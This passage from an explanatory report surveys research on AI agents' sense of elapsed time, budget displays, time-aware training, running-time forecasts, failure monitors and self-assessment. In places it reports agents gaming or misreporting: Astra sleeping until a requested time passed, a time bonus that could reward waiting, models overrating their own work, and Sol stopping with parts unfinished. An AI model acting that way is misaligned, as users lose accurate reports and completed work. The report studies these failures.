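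The scrubbed condition may exaggerate how much timestamps matter, because it also removed the model's reasoning. An agent spends most of its time on a science question thinking, so a transcript without the thinking contains little evidence of how long the run took. When the researchers left out the science questions, the typical error was a factor of only 2.0 for Fable 5.1, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for GPT-6 Astra. In 29 of its 46 answers in the scrubbed condition, Astra gave no number until the researchers asked again for a best estimate.

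Agents may partly judge time by the length of the transcript. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each harness, the number of visible events correlated with running time at 0.91 in Claude Code, slightly higher than the 0.86 for the agents' own reports. In Codex, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.48.

The three agents that accurately recalled their running times when they had a clock were still typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8 when they forecast them. A new session usually starts without the records of earlier ones, so even an exact running time from one job may be unavailable when the agent plans the next.

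### Timestamps that leave decisions unchanged

Models can also fail to act on the time even when they can see it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In each conversation, the user asks a question that depends on something the model looked up earlier, and the model can either use that result or look again. It needs to look again if the result is a stock price from three hours ago, but not if it is a university's degree requirements from three minutes ago.

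The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with different gaps before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges were confident. A model's score is the average of how often it looks again when people would and how often it answers directly when people would, so random guessing scores 50%.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Stating the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed", improved a few models by a further 1% to 4% but did not help most of them. Trouble subtracting one timestamp from another therefore explains little of the failure.

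Timestamps mainly made the models look things up more often, whether or not they needed to. Suppose a model looks again in 60% of the cases where people would and answers directly in 60% of the cases where people would, so it scores 60%. If timestamps make it look again 20 percentage points more often in both kinds of case, the rates become 80% and 40%, and the score is still 60%.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they seldom considered the time. Timestamps appeared in fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts from six Qwen3 models. Models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar gaps, so they may have used the number of turns as a rough measure of time.

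Cheng and colleagues then tried to improve the decisions. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, worked much better. It greatly raised the scores of all five open models they trained when tested on scenarios not in the training data. The largest of these models had only eight billion parameters.

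The models in TicToc are old by now, and Astra's close match to requested durations shows that a newer agent can act on a clock. TicToc also tests decisions about stale information rather than unfinished work. Still, TicToc gives reason to doubt that an agent will use an accurate figure just because it has one. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in agents that judged their search results useless but kept searching.

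### Showing the remaining budget

Showing an agent its remaining resources bears more directly on early stopping, because it can change how much the agent does. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents questions that need persistent searching and allowed up to 100 web searches and 100 page visits per question. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro used only about 14 searches on average, slightly more than when the limit was 30. The researchers found that agents stopped before their context windows were full because they had concluded that their answer was good enough or that they were stuck.

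The researchers then added a short status message after every tool result, showing how many searches and visits the agent had used and had left. They also built a larger system called BATS, which adds planning, checks each proposed answer, and starts new attempts with whatever budget is left. The table shows the share of correct answers on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions.

| Model | Plain agent | With budget display | Full BATS system |
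|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% | 14.6% | 24.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 14.0% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% | 10.7% | 14.3% |

The display's effect was small, but it was in the same direction for all three models here and on two other sets of questions. With the display and a limit of ten uses of each tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of questions correctly, about the same as the plain agent with a limit of 100, and cost 31.3% less.

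This test combined information with advice. Each status message also included an instruction to make the best use of available resources, and the agent received guidelines at the start about how to behave at different budget levels. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to give some agents only the numbers and others only the advice.

Most of the improvement in the full system came from other sources. With planning and checking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, and 24.6% when the system made it continue with new attempts. An agent that knows its remaining budget may therefore still stop too soon because it trusts its answer too much.

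A display can also prompt an agent to wrap up. Anthropic found that a visible countdown of remaining tokens was the most common trigger when Fable 5 suggested continuing in a new session. The effects may differ because an agent with 86 of 100 searches left has an obvious reason to continue, while a falling token count draws attention to an approaching end. Developers should test which effect a display has on their agent.

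### Training with a clock

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to work within a time limit. They gave it a timer it could check and first fine-tuned it mainly on about a million examples of a larger model solving problems under various limits. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on time:

- A late answer earned nothing.
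- A wrong answer that arrived on time earned a small fixed reward.
- A correct answer that arrived on time earned that amount, a reward for being correct, and a bonus for using the time available.

The bonus was proportional to

*U* = sin(π/2 × *t*/*T*)

where *t* is the time the model took and *T* is the limit. At half the limit, *U* is 0.71, and at 90% it is already 0.99. The model therefore gained from using most of its time but had almost no reason to risk the last few seconds.

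The researchers also multiplied the model's generation time by a varying factor to simulate faster or slower machines. A model trained this way cannot rely on a memorised speed and has to check the timer. One question, about the height of a cylinder, had a limit of 5.31 seconds. The model checked the timer after 0.54 seconds, worked out the answer, and checked again at 1.36 seconds before replying.

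To test the model under a tight time limit, the researchers measured how long it took on each problem without a limit, then allowed three quarters of that time. The table shows how often the model finished on time on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one set of science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Version of the model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0% | 36% | 48% |
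| Fine-tuned | 46.7% | 48% | 56% |
| Fine-tuned, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning with the time reward | 53.3% | 52% | 56% |

Fine-tuning alone produced most of the gain. If the AIME set had 30 problems, which would fit the percentages, the time reward would have added only two on-time answers to the fine-tuned model's 14. Accuracy also improved, for example from 42% to 52% on MATH, partly because late answers counted as wrong.

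Reinforcement learning that did not account for time undid most of the improvement on AIME and all of it on MATH. If larger agents behave the same way, later training that rewards only correct answers could erase what an agent has learned about managing its time.

The bonus for using time rewards elapsed time rather than work, so an agent could learn to wait before submitting a correct answer, much as Astra sometimes slept until its requested time was up. These problems also had short time limits, so we can't tell from the results whether the same training would help an agent decide to continue with a job that takes hours.

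### A forecast from machine speed

An agent can also forecast its running time without any human durations, by adding up the time it will spend writing and the time it will spend waiting for tools. Ma and colleagues divide a run's total time in the same way. With an allowance for work that the agent has to redo, the forecast is

*T* = (*W*/*v* + *n* × *c*) × *f*

where *W* is the number of tokens the agent will write, *v* is its writing speed, *n* is the number of tool calls, *c* is the average time per call and *f* is a retry factor.

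Suppose an agent expects to write 60,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and to make 90 tool calls that take three seconds each. It writes 80 tokens per second, about the speed Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured for Fable 5.1 on question-answering tasks. From experience, repairs and retries add 40%.

1. Writing takes 60,000/80 = 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes.
2. Tool calls take 90 × 3 = 270 seconds, or 4.5 minutes.
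3. Together they take 17 minutes, and the retry factor of 1.4 raises this to about 24 minutes.

The number of tokens is probably the least reliable input to the forecast. The studies of token forecasts found that agents tend to underestimate their token use. If this job needed 120,000 tokens, it would take about 41 minutes.

A forecast based on the average time per tool call can be too low if one call is slow. Suppose an agent forecasts 24 minutes for a job of 90 calls. If one of those calls runs a set of tests that takes 20 minutes, the job will take about 44 minutes. The agent should therefore list long builds and test runs separately when it plans the job.

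Despite these weaknesses, the formula is easier to correct than a guess of "two weeks". When the forecast is wrong, the user can check whether the agent wrote more than it expected, waited longer for its tools or redid more of the work.

### Replacing the guess with a log

If the harness records how long finished jobs took, the agent doesn't have to guess the inputs. This is reference class forecasting with the agent's own runs in place of human projects. Suppose the log contains 19 runs of similar jobs, which took these numbers of minutes:

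9, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22, 24, **26**, 28, 31, 33, 36, 41, 47, 55, 68, 140

The median is 26 minutes. A single 140-minute run raises the average to about 35, so the median is a better guide to a typical job.

The log also gives a range. The 19 times divide the scale into 20 intervals, including the one below the shortest run and the one above the longest. If the next job resembles the earlier ones, its time is equally likely to fall into any of these intervals. Sixteen of them lie between the second-shortest run and the second-longest, so the agent can forecast 12 to 68 minutes with 80% confidence. That range is wide, but the agent can still tell a user that the job will probably be done this morning.

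The user can check whether such forecasts are calibrated by saving each range before the job starts and comparing it with the actual time. Over 50 jobs, about 40 times should fall inside their ranges. Chance can easily move this count to 36 or 44, but a count of 30 would suggest that the ranges are too narrow. The misses should also fall about equally above and below the ranges. If nearly all of them are above, the jobs have probably grown or the agent has become slower.

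An agent can pass this check without knowing anything about the job. If it always answered "12 to 68 minutes", it would be right about 80% of the time as long as the mix of jobs stayed the same, but the forecast wouldn't help anyone choose between two jobs. Logging small fixes separately from new features should give narrower, more useful ranges.

The log could also lead an agent to keep stopping early. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop after about half an hour when it rebuilt programs, often with parts still not working. A log of those runs would lead it to expect that a whole program takes half an hour. The harness should therefore record whether each result passed an outside check, and count runs that stopped short as incomplete. Deleting those runs would make hard jobs look quicker than they are, because only the easier ones would remain.

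### Why fixed rates go out of date

An agent that knows its correct speed can still misjudge how long a task will take in a different harness, because the number of tokens it writes can change. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko moved Fable 5.1 from Claude Code to Codex, it kept writing about 80 tokens per second on the science and general knowledge questions, but wrote a median of 1.6 times as many tokens. On three command-line jobs with requested times of four or five minutes, it took 21 to 51 minutes in Codex and 9 to 13 in Claude Code.

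The company that runs the model can matter too. Some of Fable's question runs were repeated through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers. This changed the size of Fable's misses on the requested times about as much as changing the harness did.

Faster hardware shortens only the part of a job that depends on it. In the worked forecast, doubling the writing speed to 160 tokens per second would cut the total from 24 minutes to 15, rather than halving it, because the tools would take as long as before. Ma and colleagues found a related effect in text-based games. With no delay between moves, their eight-billion-parameter model beat larger, slower ones on one game under time limits of 50 to 120 seconds. When each move took about 50 seconds, the largest model did best, because speed no longer gave the small model many extra moves.

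A log of job times should record the model, harness, provider and effort setting for each run. After an upgrade, old entries can still show which jobs take longer, even if the times are all too long. If the first few jobs with a new model take half as long as the logged times, the harness can halve the old times until it has enough new ones.

### Proposed instructions

Some developers have proposed simpler remedies, mostly instructions. One bans calendar units and has the agent estimate the number of files, tool calls or tokens instead. This would keep "two weeks" out of a plan. A published version of Claude Code's prompt had a similar rule against timelines. But agents that usually guess too high in minutes seem to guess too low in tokens, so a new unit may only change the direction of the error. There is also no published evidence that such a rule makes agents keep working for longer.

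Another proposal is to tell the agent how its speed compares with a human's, for instance that it does a week of human work in about ten minutes. For a 40-hour week, that makes it 240 times faster. Stark's agent estimated six to eight hours for a phase that took ten minutes. Dividing that estimate by 240 gives 1.5 to 2 minutes, so an estimate about 40 times too long would have become one at least five times too short. If the agent had also been told that it writes 100 lines of code per minute, that figure would have been too optimistic for the port of Bun, where 64 agents together produced about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak, or about 20 each.

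An exchange rate could also make a model correct the same error twice. Fable 5 and Sol already gave much shorter estimates for themselves than for human professionals, especially on long tasks. If a model has already divided a human duration by ten and then follows an instruction to divide by 240, its estimate will be far too short.

Under other, more specific proposals, developers could list how long particular commands take in their project, since a model can't guess that a certain system needs two minutes to start. They could also have the harness add the elapsed time to every message, or tell the agent to compare the current time with a program's latest log entry before deciding that the program has frozen. The recall study suggests that agents can read such cues, but the TicToc results suggest that they won't always act on them.

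The most promising proposal seems to be logging how long each task takes and showing the agent the latest entries, because the figures would adjust as models change. No controlled test of this or of the exchange rate seems to have been published. The closest thing to a test of telling an agent that it is fast is the conversation on Replit's forum, in which the agent revised its estimate to minutes, which was still twice the actual time.

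### The chance that the job will succeed

To judge whether a job is worth continuing, an agent needs to know its chance of success as well as its running time. If each attempt takes 24 minutes, getting a success takes about 27 minutes on average when 90% of attempts succeed, but 240 minutes when only 10% do. An agent that is fast but likely to fail may have a good reason to stop.

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate monitor that tries to recognise runs that are likely to fail. It consists of several small language models trained on finished programming runs, and it learns from each run's final result which earlier moments came before a failure. At an agent's fifth tool step, and every three steps after that, the monitor reads the three latest actions and their results. It ends the run if its average failure score passes a threshold, which the researchers set using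 earlier successful runs.

The researchers tested the monitor on two models' runs from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two sets of real software faults and tasks. They replayed complete runs, so they already knew how each one had ended.

| Tasks and agent | Change in cost per solved task | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
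| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |

A version of the monitor based on another small model cut the cost by 48.1% in the last setting but kept only 83.2% of the successful runs.

On Pro with Luna, the percentages mean that the monitor stopped 40 runs that would have succeeded and 30 that would have failed. Total spending fell by about 45% and the number of solved tasks by 28%, so each solved task cost less. A company that pays for thousands of runs might accept that, but a user whose job was among the 40 would see only an agent that gave up on work it could have finished. Ordinary cost control can therefore cause early stopping even if the agent has no human norm about effort.

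Monitoring saves money only if it prevents enough wasted work. If *g* is the share of the original cost that it avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the original cost, and *r* the share of successful runs it wrongly stops, then cost per solved task falls when

*g* > *m* + *r*

Claude Opus 5 was much better than the small monitor at predicting which of Sonnet's runs on Verified would fail. Stopping runs on its advice saved 16.0% of the cost, but getting that advice added 44.9%, so each solved task cost about a third more.

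Failing runs were longer on the whole, but when Liang and colleagues compared runs at points where they had cost similar amounts, the number of steps so far predicted failure about as well as chance. The trained monitor did only somewhat better. On Luna's runs, it gave the failing run the higher score in about 62% of these comparisons, against 50% for guessing. An agent can't yet rely on a cheap monitor to predict whether it will succeed.

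### The quality of the work

An agent also has to judge its work accurately to tell whether it has finished. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to score their own work on ProgramBench from 0 to 100. Both rated their work about 20 points too high on average, often giving it around 80, while their rebuilt programs passed an average of 65.1% and 60.5% of the hidden tests, respectively. Their ratings also varied little with how well each program worked.

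Opus 5 usually made the opposite error and rated itself too low. For example, it gave itself 86 on two runs that passed 99.5% and 96.7% of the tests. The models themselves may not be the reason for this difference, because the researchers also changed the question. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to print a score before they stopped, based on their "own sense of effort", which could mean how hard they had tried. Opus 5 was asked separately afterwards how well it had done, and such a question may suggest that something is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol was asked the same later question and still rated itself too highly, so the change of question can't fully explain the difference.

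An agent that overrates or underrates its work could stop at the wrong time even with a perfect clock. Suppose an agent knows it has used 20 of its 60 minutes but believes its program is 80% correct when it is 60% correct. Knowing the time more accurately won't help it find the missing features, but tests it can run might. An agent that underrates good work could spend the remaining 40 minutes on unnecessary changes and break something.

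### Limits for the people who review the work

Some human-sized limits may be worth keeping even if agents learn to forecast their own speed perfectly, because people usually have to check what agents produce. Suppose an agent writes 3,000 lines of code in 24 minutes and a careful reviewer can read 300 lines an hour. The review would take ten hours, more than a working day. A one-day estimate for this feature would therefore be roughly right for the whole project, even though it greatly overestimates the agent's writing time.

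People can review only so much work at once, which is a good reason for an agent to deliver small changes but does not justify a false estimate. An agent could say that the rest of the work will take it about 20 minutes, that the result will probably take a day to review, and that it can continue or wait while the user checks the first part. The user can then decide based on the time actually required. If the agent says instead that the work will take two weeks, the user may cancel a feature that needs only a day of review.

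An agent can also finish the whole job in one session and submit it as a series of small changes for people to review in order. The main drawback is that later changes may depend on an early decision that the reviewer rejects. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the reviewer will reject the agent's database design, and the work that depends on it takes the agent another ten minutes. Continuing wastes three minutes of agent time on average, while waiting for approval could take an hour if the reviewer is in a meeting.

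An agent should wait for approval before a step that is expensive or hard to undo, such as deleting customer records, even if the step takes two seconds. The decision to pause should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how much of the reviewer's time it would take, not on how long a person would have needed to do the work.
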